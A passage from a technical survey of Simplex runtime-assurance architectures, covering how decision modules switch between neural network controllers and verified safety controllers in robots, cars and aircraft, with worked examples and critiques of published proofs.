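where m is greater than 1. At its current rate of change, h would then take at least m periods to reach zero. The state must also be far enough from its limits that it cannot cross them within m periods. After the adversarial inputs, with only the solar panels connected, the safety controller kept control for an average of 7 periods with m = 2, 11 with m = 3 and 16 with m = 4.

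This rule is a heuristic, because h may change faster once the complex controller is back. A mistake cannot make the machine unsafe, since the ordinary test still runs at every decision. A larger m leaves the complex controller idle for longer, but it improved retraining in the experiments. Damare and colleagues retrained the network while the safety controller was in charge, and the retrained network still failed on some of the adversarial states with m = 2 but on none with m = 3 or 4.

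Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, had used a similar margin for groups of robots, each with its own decision module. In a simulated flock of 15, the safety controllers were active 2.5 per cent of the time on average and prevented every collision. The flock also settled after about 18 seconds instead of 40. In their simulated microgrid, however, the voltage rose towards its limit, the safety controller pulled it down, and the complex controller took over again, with a sudden change in voltage at each switch. Their switching test also leaves out the error term λ, as Damare and colleagues point out.

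Repeated switching can cause a worse problem than sudden changes. Kloos and Majumdar, in *Supervisor Synthesis for Controller Upgrades* (2013), give an example in which two controllers each bring a machine to rest, but switching between them drives it away. The state spirals towards the origin in near-circles under the old controller, and in ellipses twice as wide as they are high under the new one. In both cases, its distance from the origin shrinks by about 1 per cent per second.

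If the state starts one unit above the origin, the new controller takes it to almost two units right of the origin in a quarter turn. If the old controller then takes over for a quarter turn, the state moves to almost two units below the origin. Another quarter turn under the new controller takes it to nearly four units left of the origin. The distance from the origin almost doubles with every half turn. In a Simplex architecture with a bounded recoverable region, the switch would stop this growth at the boundary, but the machine might circle there without ever settling.

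Kloos and Majumdar prevent this by limiting how often the controllers alternate. Each controller has its own Lyapunov function, which falls at a rate of at least λ₀. At a switch, the value can jump by a factor of at most μ, because the two functions measure the same state differently. The machine settles if the average time between switches is longer than

(ln μ)/λ₀,

since the decrease between switches then outweighs the jumps. Their decision module only has to count the periods since earlier switches to decide when the new controller may return.

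In the example, λ₀ is 0.02 per second and μ is 2, so the average time between switches must exceed 34.7 seconds. The safety rule switches the new controller off after at most seven periods of 0.79 seconds, so the old one has to run for much longer to raise the average. As a result, the new controller runs for 6 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent under the unstable rule. For a simulated bicycle, whose controllers act much faster, an average of 27 milliseconds was enough. Under periodic disturbances, the bicycle's new controller ran for 71 to 82 per cent of the time, which was over 99 per cent of the time that the safety rule allowed.

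The calculation requires a Lyapunov function for the complex controller as well as the safety controller. An unverified neural network has no proven Lyapunov function, so the margin in BC-Simplex reduces the alternation but does not guarantee that the voltage settles.

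## Learned controllers behind the switch (2017–2025)

Keeping a machine safe, unlike making it settle, requires no Lyapunov function for the complex controller. The ellipsoid method and reachability allow for every command that the actuators accept, so they cover any complex controller, including a neural network with a million parameters. However, engineers also use learning in other parts of the loop. A network may estimate the machine's state from camera images, model its motion or even act as the safety controller, and the proofs depend on those parts.

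### What each learned part changes

| Learned part | Ellipsoid method | Reachability | What remains of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex controller | same ellipsoid, with a margin for every possible command | same switching set, or a check of the actual command | all of it |
| Perception used by the decision module | larger margin | computation starts from a set of states instead of one | all of it if the error has a known bound, otherwise none |
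| Plant model | the inequalities must hold for every model within the error bound | each rate of change becomes a range | all of it if the error has a known bound, otherwise none |
| Safety controller | the standard inequalities do not apply, because the command is no longer Kz | software must bound the network's commands or check a specific plan | only what the designer or the decision module verifies |

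The only drawback of a learned complex controller is an earlier switch. At 6 m/s, the cart's decision module has to switch 1.25 m before the edge of the recoverable region to allow for any command the network might issue. If the module checks the command the network has issued, this distance falls to 0.6 m if the command holds the speed constant, and to zero if it applies full braking.

Perception errors affect both methods. Suppose a network estimates the cart's position to within 0.2 m and its speed to within 0.2 m/s. The ellipse rule has to lower its limit from 420 to 380 to be sure that the true state is within 420. This shrinks the permitted area from 180 to about 162. The reachability rule has to treat a cart measured at 5 m and 6 m/s as being at 5.2 m and 6.2 m/s. After the worst possible period, that cart might not stop until 10.33 m, so the module switches. With exact measurements,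 it would have let the complex controller continue.

Neither method guarantees anything without a bound on the network's error. If the network puts the cart at 5 m when it is really at 6.5 m and moving at 6 m/s, the module leaves the complex controller in charge, although full braking would stop the cart only at 10.1 m. A bound for a network usually comes from test data, so it holds only for a certain share of readings, under conditions like those of the tests. If it holds for 99.9 per cent of readings and the module takes ten readings a second, the bound fails once every 100 seconds on average. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends that a perception component output "unknown" when its uncertainty is too high, so that the decision module can switch.

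A learned plant model also needs an error bound. The cart's ellipse of area 231 stays invariant as long as the motor delivers between 85 and 100 per cent of the command, so a motor constant fitted to data is good enough if its error is certain to keep the motor's output within that range. A small average error does not establish this, because the error may be large in the few states where it matters.

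A learned safety controller is the hardest case because the linear matrix inequalities assume a command of the form Kz, and a neural network's commands do not have that form. For a small network, the sector bounds used earlier for the pendulum's sine can help, since tanh, a common activation function, always lies between zero and its input. Larger networks need a different approach, such as checking the individual commands the network outputs.

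### An aircraft and a racing car

*Formally Verified Switching Logic for Recoverability of Aircraft Controller* (2021) puts a neural network behind the switch and keeps a conventional safety controller, the linear-quadratic regulator. This is a linear controller whose gains minimise a weighted sum of squared errors and commands. Engineers already knew a zone in which this regulator keeps the aircraft from stalling, accelerating too hard or overloading its structure. Switching at the edge of that zone is safe but gives the network little time in control. The researchers used reachability to find a larger zone from which the regulator always returns the aircraft to the known one within a fixed time. The aircraft stayed safe in simulations.

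This resembles the 2014 design by Bak and colleagues, in which the safety controller had to return the machine to an ellipsoid, but it adds a deadline. Starting at 5 m and 6 m/s, the cart takes about 1.15 seconds to return to its ellipse under its linear controller, so a one-second deadline would exclude that state.

Musau and colleagues designed a switch for a one-tenth-scale racing car that does not rely on a known safe zone. It uses the real-time reachability algorithm from the 2014 design to predict collisions. Twenty times a second, the decision module computes boxes that contain every position the car could reach in the next second if the current steering and speed commands stayed fixed. If any box touches a wall or an obstacle, the module switches away from the learned controller. The learned controller must then issue safe commands for 25 periods, or 1.25 seconds, before it regains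 control.

They trained four controllers in simulation, at 1 m/s on a track without obstacles. Two learned to imitate a path-following controller. One of these used camera images and had about 1.6 million parameters. The other used nine distances from a LiDAR, a laser range sensor, and had fewer than 5,000. The remaining two controllers learned by trial and error to make progress around the track. One had the same network shape as the small LiDAR controller and was trained with the Soft Actor-Critic algorithm. The other only multiplied 271 LiDAR distances by a set of weights.

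The table shows how much of the time each controller drove when there were six traffic cones on the simulated track.

| Learned controller | At 0.5 m/s | At 1.0 m/s | At 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, imitation | 78% | 54% | 38% |
| LiDAR network, imitation | 83% | 61% | 33% |
| LiDAR network, trial and error | 43% | 13% | 9% |
| Linear weights, trial and error | 67% | 46% | 27% |

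The network trained by trial and error was in control the least because it had learned to finish laps as fast as possible and took corners aggressively. This supports the warning by Hobbs and colleagues that a machine with a poor complex controller stays safe but runs mostly on its backup controller.

However, the car collided in 93 of 1,440 simulated runs even with the switch active. Of these collisions, 53 happened at 1.5 m/s with the two imitation controllers.

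### Why one second was too short

The check on the racing car establishes that the car will hit nothing in the next second if the command stays the same. Unlike the check in the 2014 design, it does not establish that the safety controller could still keep the car safe afterwards.

Suppose the cart is at the middle of the track, moving right at 10 m/s, and the complex controller holds that speed. In one second the cart would be exactly at the end of the track, so the one-second check passes. At the next decision, 0.1 s later, the cart is at 1 m and the check fails, but the cart needs 10 m to stop and only 9 m remain. When the complex controller holds its speed, the check triggers the switch too late at any speed above 9 m/s. At low speeds the module switches earlier than necessary. At 2 m/s it switches at 8 m, although the complex controller could safely continue until 9.4 m.

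Musau and colleagues chose a one-second horizon after measuring how long the real car took to stop from speeds below 1.5 m/s. The simulator models friction differently, so the simulated car needed a longer horizon, which eliminated the collisions. But a longer horizon makes it less realistic to assume a fixed command. A car that keeps its steering angle for two seconds in a bend will usually hit a wall, whereas a real controller would straighten the wheels. Predicting the controller's later commands would avoid these false alarms, but for a neural network that takes camera images as input, this requires generating the images the camera would capture from each possible position.

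Musau and colleagues recorded no collisions in 80 runs with the real car. The track had no obstacles and was mostly less than a metre wide, so the reachability boxes often touched a wall and the learned controllers drove for only 9 to 26 per cent of the time on average. The runs therefore tested the safety controller more than the learned ones.

### Other cars on the track

In their extended study, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, added moving cars and also ran each controller without the switch. They kept the camera network and compared it with two conventional controllers. One, called pure pursuit, follows a fixed path along the middle of the track. The other, the disparity extender, steers towards the widest gap and had won a competition for these cars in 2019. The opponents used the disparity extender at 0.5 m/s. The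 team tested every combination of controller, three speeds, two or three cars, and obstacles or none, with five one-minute runs each. (The results list two or three opponents, but a footnote gives this as the total number of cars.)

Converting their percentages into runs gives these totals:

| Complex controller | Runs with a collision, no switch | Runs with a collision, with the switch |
|---|---|---|
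| Pure pursuit | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Camera network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Disparity extender | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The switch reduced the total number of collisions from 81 to 22, and the remaining collisions all happened in the two-car setting. Musau and colleagues write that collisions decreased for all three controllers, but they increased for the disparity extender. All ten of its collisions happened at 0.5 m/s, where it had none without the switch. The module rated about 17.5 per cent of the extender's commands safe, with almost no variation between runs, so the runs probably failed in the same way.

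One possible cause is the safety controller, a slower version of the disparity extender that drives at no more than 0.3 m/s and stops within 0.5 m of an obstacle. An opponent moving at 0.5 m/s could run into the car from behind. However, this would not explain why no collisions happened with three cars.

The team wanted to evaluate the switching logic, so they did not verify the safety controller. They point out that their architecture therefore has no guarantee, even though the reachability algorithm does. Even the algorithm's result depends on the module's assumption that opponents will keep their speed and direction for the whole horizon, which no longer holds if one swerves.

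They again eliminated the remaining collisions with a much longer horizon, and the safety controller then drove far more of the time.

### The price of uncertainty

Musau and colleagues also measured how uncertainty about the car's model and position affects the switch, in more than 6,000 one-minute runs. They had estimated the model's parameters from driving data, so they replaced each parameter with a range to allow for errors. The module received the car's exact position from the simulator in half of the comparison and used a *particle filter* in the other half. A particle filter represents the position as many guesses and updates them with sensor data. The module computed reachable sets for all the guesses rather than for their average.

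| Uncertainty in the model's parameters | Time under the camera network, exact position | Time under the camera network, particle filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 77% |
| 10% | 80% | 73% |
| 20% | 63% | 58% |
| 30% | 45% | 42% |
| 40% | 37% | 18% |
| 45% | 38% | 2% |

Errors of up to 10 per cent have little effect, but as they grow beyond that, the camera network is soon used very little. Between the first and last rows, the total area of the boxes grew about 16-fold with the exact position and 240-fold with the particle filter. Uncertainty about the other cars had less effect, because it mattered only when they were close.

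The calculation was fast enough to run on the car's own computer, an Nvidia Jetson TX2. The team allowed it 25 milliseconds in each 50-millisecond control period. The average calculation took about 10 milliseconds, and no more than 0.03 per cent exceeded the limit. With a limit of 10 milliseconds, up to 1.6 per cent did. Average times were low partly because the algorithm stops a pass as soon as a box touches a wall, which happened often on the narrow track.

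At 1 m/s with a 25-millisecond limit, the longest calculations averaged 31.6 milliseconds and varied widely between runs. The team used ordinary Linux, which does not guarantee when a task will run, and did not derive a worst-case execution time. A late result is harmless only if the safety controller can still take over in time. The 2014 design meets this condition, but the racing car's check does not establish it.

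### A pendulum and a rover with isolated networks

Nesti and colleagues built two systems in which the network cannot interfere with the safety software. Both use a *hypervisor*, a program that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. The network runs in one virtual machine, while the decision module and the safety controller run in another, with their own processor cores and direct control of the motors.

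Their first system is a rotary pendulum, a rod that swings freely on the end of a motor-driven arm. A network with 769 parameters balances it, and a linear controller is the backup. The decision module switches to the linear controller when z leaves the ellipsoid zᵀPz ≤ 1 and returns control to the network when zᵀPz falls below 0.1. It also checks that the network's output is fresh, so the linear controller can take over if Linux delivers a command late. In their demonstration, someone pushed the pendulum hard, and the linear controller brought it back towards upright before the network resumed control.

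Nesti and colleagues point out that the module should test a prediction of the next state, to allow for the decision period. They left out the prediction because the system's timing was tight and because the ellipsoid is usually much smaller than the true recoverable region. The problem that prediction guards against never occurred in their tests.

The same shortcut would be safe for the cart, because from any state in the ellipse of area 231 it can still stop on the track after 0.1 s of the worst command. But showing this requires an exact braking formula, which the pendulum doesn't have. Nesti and colleagues instead simulated recovery from sampled points on the edge of the ellipsoid, with the model's parameters varied by 5 per cent, and found no failures. They note that sampling gives no absolute guarantee.

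A complete exchange with the network, including its calculation, took up to 3.976 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond period. The ellipsoid test did not cause this tight timing, since computing zᵀPz took less than half a microsecond.

The second system is a wheeled rover that drives down a corridor about two metres wide. Its network steers using three LiDAR distances, and a camera detects the QR code that marks the end of the course. The safety software uses only the LiDAR. Nesti and colleagues excluded the camera because lighting and perspective can distort its images and because its distance estimates are less accurate. An error in interpreting an image therefore cannot corrupt the decision module's input, although a LiDAR fault could.

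The rover's switching rule uses three zones defined by distance to the nearest obstacle, rather than an ellipsoid or a reachable set. The safety controller limits the speed to 1.5 m/s in the outermost zone and 1 m/s in the middle one. In the innermost, it stops the rover until a person confirms that it may continue. The team set the distances by experiment because the wheels slid on the corridor floor. They tested the zones ahead of the rover by driving it at a wall at about 3 m/s, and it stopped in time. They made the side zones smaller than this test would justify because larger ones would have stopped the rover constantly in the narrow corridor.

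When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safety controller commanded a stop within one 100-millisecond period. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the rover swerved more and the zones slowed it several times, but it reached the end without an emergency stop. These tests support the design for this rover on this floor. On a more slippery floor, stopping distances would be longer and the zones might be too small.

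### A stored plan instead of a verified controller

All of the designs so far need a safety controller that engineers can trust, even if they have not proved that it works, as with the racing car. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removed this requirement. In this design, both controllers may be neural networks, and the decision module accepts only plans that it has checked itself.

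In each period, the architecture works as follows:

1. The complex controller proposes one command.
2. The backup controller extends it into a plan, a sequence of commands that starts with the proposed one and is meant to bring the machine to safety.
3. The decision module checks by simulation, or by reachability if there are disturbances, that the plan keeps the machine safe forever. After the last command in the plan, the machine repeats that command indefinitely.
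4. If the plan passes, the module stores it in place of the old one. If it fails or the check takes too long, the module keeps the old plan.
5. The module carries out the first command of the stored plan and removes it.

Suppose the cart is at 5 m and moving right at 7 m/s, and the stored plan is to brake at full power for 14 periods and then command zero. The complex controller proposes full power to the right. After that command, even full braking would not stop the cart until 11.35 m, so no continuation is safe. The module rejects the proposal and carries out the first braking command of the stored plan. If it rejects every later proposal too, the cart stops at 9.9 m.

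The safety proof is by induction. The machine starts with a safe plan. In each period, the module either replaces it with another safe plan or follows it for one more step, and the rest of a safe plan is still safe. The proof doesn't depend on how either controller works, so it holds even if the backup controller outputs nonsense.

A poor backup controller makes the switch more conservative. Suppose the cart is moving at 7 m/s in the middle of the track and the complex controller again proposes one period of full power. Full braking afterwards would stop the cart at 6.35 m, so the command is safe. But if the backup controller plans to brake at only half power, its plan ends at almost 12 m, and the module rejects it. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the complex controller always keeps control if its commands are all recoverable, the backup controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists,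 and the module accepts every safe plan. Few real backup controllers and modules will meet the last two conditions exactly.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on robots that start around a circle and cross to the opposite side, using an optimisation program for both controllers. They also tested it on simulated groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision. When the checks were added, all the aircraft crossed the circle and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart, in a manoeuvre that resembled a roundabout.

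But the plan is a fixed list of commands, so it cannot react to anything unexpected. If the cart has stopped at 9.9 m and its plan repeats the command zero, a slope that accelerates it by just 0.01 m/s² will push it off the track in about 4.5 seconds. No fixed command keeps a pendulum upright for long. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that such a plan could end in a region where a simple feedback controller is known to be stable. That region could be an ellipsoid. The designer would again have to verify a controller, but only for the end of the plan.

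Like the others, this method needs an accurate plant model and state estimate, so the assumptions about perception and the plant model in the table still apply. It removes the assumption in the last row, at least for machines that can safely stop.

### Could any control still keep the machine safe?

In 2017 Chen and Sankaranarayanan had gone further with a monitor whose calculation involves neither controller. It checks whether some sequence of commands within the actuators' limits could keep the machine safe for a short time, whatever the disturbances. The answer depends only on the machine, so engineers can retrain or replace its controller without changing the monitor.

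The monitor works for machines with linear dynamics and bounded disturbances. For each future moment up to its horizon, it calculates how far the disturbances could move the machine and shrinks the safe set by that amount. It then checks whether some sequence of commands would bring the machine, without disturbances, into the smaller set. This check is a *linear program*, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The software does most of the matrix calculations in advance.

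Suppose gusts of wind can accelerate the cart by up to 0.5 m/s² in either direction. In one second they could move it 0.25 m, so the monitor lowers the position limit for that time from 10 m to 9.75 m. A cart at 5 m moving at 7 m/s would reach 9.5 m after one second of full braking, which is within the limit. In 1.4 seconds the wind could move the cart 0.49 m, which lowers the limit to 9.51 m, and the cart would be at 9.9 m. A monitor that looks 1.4 seconds ahead therefore raises an alert, but one that looks only one second ahead does not.

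The monitor can also fail to raise an alert when an ordinary Simplex switch needs one. If the cart's safety controller brakes at only half power, it cannot keep a cart at 5 m moving at 6 m/s safe, because the cart would stop at 12.2 m. Full braking would stop the cart at 8.6 m, so without wind the monitor raises no alert. A decision module would have to either use the commands the monitor finds, which the same linear program can supply, or restrict the monitor to commands the safety controller would issue.

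Chen and Sankaranarayanan prove that the monitor raises an alert at least one period before the machine becomes unsafe, but one period may be too short to prevent the failure. In 18 of 100 runs on one simulated motor, the alert came only one period, or 0.05 seconds, in advance.

Chen and Sankaranarayanan tested the monitor in 2,100 simulated runs of seven systems, including a pendulum and an F-16, all with conventional controllers. In all 163 runs that became unsafe, the monitor raised an alert first. It also raised alerts in 179 runs that stayed safe. They regard these as near misses, because a worse disturbance could have caused a failure. In one F-16 test, 63 of 100 runs became unsafe and another 35 stayed safe but had alerts. When they doubled the range of commands, all 100 runs stayed safe without an alert. The monitor can thus show that a machine needs stronger actuators, whichever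 controller it has.

With linear programming, the slowest step took 10.4 milliseconds of a 20-millisecond period. The monitor predicted only 0.2 to 0.5 seconds ahead in these tests, so the results are little evidence about machines that take longer to stop.

### Learning the switch itself

Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, replaced the switching rule with a learned one to avoid sudden changes of control, which can themselves be harmful. For example, a pacemaker that jumps from 65 to 120 beats per minute can make a patient dizzy. Their system steers a small car with a weighted average of two commands instead of choosing one. One command comes from a neural network that processes camera images, and the other from a conventional program that detects the edges of the lane.

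The system learns the weights and the car's speed by trial and error. Its reward increases with speed, falls by half when the camera detects only one edge of the lane, and becomes a large penalty when it detects neither. After training, the network had a weight of about 0.95 on straight sections and 0.8 in curves. The car left the track 60 per cent less often than with the network alone, and drove faster.

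Ramakrishna and colleagues present the method only for constraints that a machine may occasionally violate with some penalty, and their car still left the track three times in ten laps at 0.65 m/s. During early trials, the system sometimes chose the wrong action in states it had not encountered in training. More training fixed this on their small tracks, but trial and error cannot cover every state of a larger system. They also compared the controllers on a track that the system had trained on, so the results may be better than they would be on a new track.

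The lane program classified 89.6 per cent of test images correctly, and at high speed the vehicle left the track more often under its control than under the network's, so it was not a safety controller in the usual sense. The same program also supplied the reward, so lane-detection errors affected both the steering and what the system learned.

Averaging also invalidates the proofs of the earlier methods, because a mixture of a safe command and an unsafe one may be unsafe. At 5 m and 7 m/s, the cart's safety controller brakes at 5 m/s², which is just enough to keep it on the track. If the complex controller commands full power to the right and has a weight of 0.8, the average is 3 m/s² to the right, and the cart runs off the track. Two safe commands can also have an unsafe average. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, averaging their commands sends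 the vehicle straight into it.

A switch that plans by simulating a sample of possible futures has a similar weakness, since the sample may miss one that leads to a crash. The designer can still use learned weights or planning and keep the guarantee by treating the whole combination as the complex controller and placing it behind a verified decision module. The handover to the safety controller may still be abrupt, but it will seldom be necessary if the learned part already brakes near the edge of the recoverable region.

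## Recoverable regions enlarged or recomputed during operation (2023–2026)

A recoverable region fixed in advance has to be safe under every condition the machine may later encounter. Suppose the cart's track tilts by about 15 degrees, to the left on some days and to the right on others. Gravity accelerates the cart downhill at 2.5 m/s², so full braking slows it at only 2.5 m/s² when it rolls downhill, but at 7.5 m/s² when it rolls uphill. A region that has to be safe every day must assume the weaker braking in both directions, which shrinks its area from 333 to 267. A decision module that is given the day's tilt can use a region with an area of 311.

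Learned controllers made this problem more pressing. A network trained in simulation often behaves differently on the real machine, so engineers want it to keep learning there, where the ground may change quickly from icy to rough. A single linear model computed around one operating point describes such a machine poorly. Since 2023, several groups have therefore moved part of the proof from the design stage into operation.

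### Solving the inequalities again at the current state

*Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2024) lets a neural network keep learning while it controls a real machine. The team includes Sha and Caccamo, who worked on the 2014 run-time check. As in the original method, the designer uses linear matrix inequalities to find an ellipsoid zᵀPz ≤ 1 in advance. The decision module hands control to the safety controller when zᵀPz reaches a threshold below 1, which was 0.65 in the tests on a real robot.

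The new part is the safety controller, which has no fixed gains. While the network runs, a parallel process repeatedly updates the matrices A and B for the latest measured state z₀, then solves a second set of inequalities for new gains and a smaller ellipsoid, called a *patch*. The patch is centred on χz₀, where χ is a number the designer chooses, and its edge passes through z₀. With χ = 0.3, a cart at 5 m and 6 m/s would get a patch centred on 1.5 m and 1.8 m/s. The safety controller steers towards this centre for a set number of periods, and then the network takes over again.

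In the second set of inequalities, one makes the state approach the centre by a fixed factor in each period, even if the model is slightly wrong. The others keep the shape of the patch close to that of the outer ellipsoid, so that the patch fits inside it. The outer ellipsoid never changes, so the network gains no extra room to operate, but the safety controller uses a model that suits the machine's current state.

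The proof assumes a limit on how quickly the model's error can vary between states in the patch. It then treats the error as zero at the centre, which does not follow from that assumption. If the centre is a cart at 1.5 m moving at 1.8 m/s, for example, the cart drifts away from it, and these equations count that drift as model error. As written, the proof covers only centres at which the machine could stay.

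Mao, Cai and Sha (2025), in *Real-DRL*, use an assumption that allows for the drift. The model's error only has to stay below a fixed bound throughout the patch. They also drop the outer ellipsoid as the switching boundary. The network may act anywhere in a box that covers a fraction η of each safety limit. When the state reaches the edge of the box, the module updates the model and solves inequalities that require four things:

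- The patch lies within the safety limits.
- The safety controller's commands stay within the actuators' limits.
- The patch contains the state at which the switch happened.
- The state returns to the box despite the model's error.

With η = 0.6, the cart's box would be |x| ≤ 6 and |v| ≤ 6, and a cart in its worst corner can stop at 9.6 m. With η = 0.7, the worst corner leads to 11.9 m, so no safety controller could help and the inequalities would have no solution. The theorem covers only states where a solution exists, and Mao and colleagues do not prove that one exists everywhere on the edge of the box. In the 2014 design, the complex controller could continue only after a check had succeeded. In Mao and colleagues' design, the search for a proof begins after the network has lost control, so if the search fails, the machine has no verified controller.

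The published settings also break one of the theorem's conditions. For a simulated four-legged robot, the switch happens at 60 per cent of a safety limit. The patch is then centred at 9 per cent of the limit and extends 30 per cent to either side, so it reaches only 39 per cent, and the safety controller would start outside it. For the real robot, the patch reaches 48 per cent. Mao and colleagues also list a value of 0.3 for η there, which makes the patch large enough, but the model's error is then too large for a different condition. The robot tests are therefore empirical evidence without the theorem's support.

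An additional routine handles errors above the assumed bound by comparing the last measured state with the model's prediction and correcting the next command. The theorem does not cover this correction. The printed formula also has the wrong sign, so if an unexpected slope accelerated the cart to the right, the formula would add a push to the right.

Solving inequalities takes much longer than evaluating zᵀPz. The robots' control period is 33 milliseconds. For the simulated robot's inequalities, Mao and colleagues measured these times with a solver they wrote in C:

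| Computer | Time to solve (ms) |
|---|---|
| Desktop | 13.8 |
| Mini PC | 33.3 |
| Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin | 35.7 |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | 149.9 |

These times are measurements, not worst-case bounds. On the Raspberry Pi, a cart moving at 6 m/s would travel 0.9 m before the new gains were ready. Mao and colleagues rely on the gap between the box and the safety limits to absorb such delays, but their theorem does not account for them. Cao and colleagues report solve times of 10 to 40 milliseconds and avoid the wait by solving continuously in the background. The gains are therefore ready at the switch, but they are computed from a slightly earlier state.

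### Robots that learn from their safety controller

In both designs, the safety controller also helps train the network. Cao and colleagues replace the network's unsafe commands in its training data with the safety controller's commands. Mao and colleagues keep a separate store of experience for each controller and draw more training examples from the safety controller's store when the machine is close to its limits. Both designs aim to make the network seldom trigger the switch, which reduces the time under the safety controller but does not enlarge any recoverable region.

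Cao and colleagues first tested this on a simulated pendulum on a cart. They trained the network with randomly varying friction, then set the friction outside the training range to imitate the difference between a simulator and a real machine. They compared the trained network alone, a network that kept learning without protection, and their own design, each from three starting states. After two to five further episodes of learning, only their design had kept the state inside the ellipsoid.

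They report a similar contrast on a real four-legged robot. The network had learned to walk at 0.6 m/s in simulation, and the real robot had to walk at 0.35 m/s. With the safety controller available, the robot stayed within its limits from the first 15-second episode. After 20 episodes, or five minutes of walking, the team turned the safety controller off for a demonstration, and the network alone kept the robot safe.

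Mao and colleagues repeated the real-robot test with added disturbances that were new to the network. They kicked the robot, pushed it sideways, dropped a load of about 4 pounds on its back and randomly altered the network's commands. The robot stayed safe in all three combinations of disturbances they demonstrated.

Their broadest comparison was in a simulator, where a robot had to pass four waypoints on rough ground with patches of ice. After 4,500 episodes of training, two Simplex-type designs with fixed models failed after two waypoints, one when the robot fell and the other when it hit an obstacle. The updated safety controller completed the course by itself in 55.5 seconds. With the network, it took 45.3 seconds and used 19 per cent less energy.

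The designs with fixed models failed on changing ground, which supports updating the model. However, the results list only one outcome per design, so they do not show how often each would fail. The team also chose the disturbances on the real robot, and a harder kick might exceed the error bound.

### A deadline for recovery

A patch brings the machine back within a few periods, but the original inequalities include no deadline. Adhikary and Dey add a deadline and solve all their inequalities at design time. During operation, the decision module chooses among several safety controllers.

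The designer specifies a safe region, a smaller preferred region and a deadline for returning to it. Let r_S be the distance from the operating point to the farthest point of the safe region, and r_P the distance to the nearest edge of the preferred region. If the deadline is N periods away, the Lyapunov function V has to fall in each period by at least the fraction

α = 1 − (r_P/r_S)^(2/N).

Suppose r_S is five times r_P, the period is 20 milliseconds and the deadline is 2 seconds. Then N is 100, and V has to fall by 3.2 per cent per period, or by 6.2 per cent if the deadline is 1 second. The software searches for the largest ellipsoid in the safe region whose controller achieves the required rate.

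The formula does not quite guarantee the deadline, because V can fall while the distance grows, as it did along the flattened ellipses in Kloos and Majumdar's example. The definition of stability that Adhikary and Dey start from includes a constant for this effect, but their proof drops it. For an ellipsoid twice as long as it is wide, the required rate in the example would be 4.5 per cent instead of 3.2.

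A deadline also makes the recoverable region smaller. If the cart has to stop within one second, it can recover only from speeds up to 5 m/s, and its region shrinks from 333 to 192. Adhikary and Dey found the same trade-off for a simulated pendulum. With a 1-second deadline, the regions were too small to use. With 2 seconds, the software found controllers that sample the state every 20 to 60 milliseconds, and with 2.5 seconds it found some that sample only every 240 milliseconds.

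Slow sampling is useful because it leaves processor time for other programs. The module normally picks the controller with the largest predicted drop in V among those whose ellipsoids contain the current state. If the control program exceeds its share of the processor and the machine is becoming safer, the module restricts this choice to controllers with slower sampling. In one pendulum simulation, it started with a 160-millisecond controller and switched to an 80-millisecond one once the state entered that controller's ellipsoid.

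The safety argument for this switching is the same as for Wang and colleagues' union of ellipsoids, but it covers only the moments when the controller samples the state. A cart could cross a limit and return between two samples, since at 6 m/s it travels 1.8 m in 300 milliseconds, the longest sampling period in the aircraft test. The argument also does not account for the noise in Adhikary and Dey's model. They tested the design only in simulations of linearised equations, for the pendulum and for an aircraft's pitching motion.

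### Adding states as the machine meets them

In *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties*, Maderbacher and colleagues (2023) use reachability computations to enlarge the recoverable region during operation. They first compute a fixpoint to verify an initial region in advance. When the complex controller is about to take the machine out of this region, the decision module runs a reachability computation from the predicted state. If the safety controller would bring the machine back without breaking a constraint, the complex controller may continue, and the module adds the newly verified states to the region. A journal version followed in 2025.

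The 2014 design made a similar check but did not keep the result. Suppose the cart's starting region is the ellipse of area 231 and the cart reaches 5 m at 6 m/s. A successful computation produces a series of boxes leading from this state back to the ellipse. Each box is computed from the whole of the previous one, so every state in the boxes is recoverable and the module can store them all. The next time the cart passes through them, the module only has to look up the state.

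This works best for a machine that repeats its movements, such as the car on a race track in one of the case studies. A network that is still learning keeps reaching new states, and each may need a new computation. Jäger and colleagues warn that proofs computed on demand can miss their deadlines on small processors. As in the 2014 design, a late answer should then cause only an unnecessary switch. The stored region also depends on the model used to verify it, so the module has to discard the region if the brakes wear out.

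### A separate region for each operating condition

Jäger and colleagues do the demanding computation in advance and split it by operating condition, so the module only has to combine the results during operation. Their example is a delivery robot that follows a path along a pavement and must stay within 1 m of it. The state consists of the robot's sideways distance from the path and its heading error. The operating condition is the path's curvature, because a bend can make recovery easier on one side and harder on the other.

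The first stage finds an ellipse in which the safety controller works at every curvature. It uses *contraction analysis*, which examines whether neighbouring trajectories approach each other. Let d be the small gap between two of them. It changes at the rate

d′ = Jd,

where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix that describes how each rate of change responds to a small change in each state variable. The squared size of the gap, dᵀPd, then changes at the rate dᵀ(PJ + JᵀP)d. If the matrix PJ + JᵀP is negative definite throughout the ellipse, all gaps shrink. One of the two trajectories can be that of a robot already on the path with the right heading. That robot stays on the path, so every other trajectory in the ellipse approaches it, and the ellipse is invariant.

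For a linear machine, J is A + BK, and the condition is the same as in the original ellipsoid method. For the robot, J varies with the state and the curvature, so the software tests whole boxes of states, using ranges in place of exact values for the entries in J, and halves any box that fails. For example, the sideways error changes at a rate equal to the speed times the sine of the heading error. The corresponding entry in J is the speed times the cosine of that error, which lies between 0.88 and 1 times the speed if the heading error is at most 0.5 radians.

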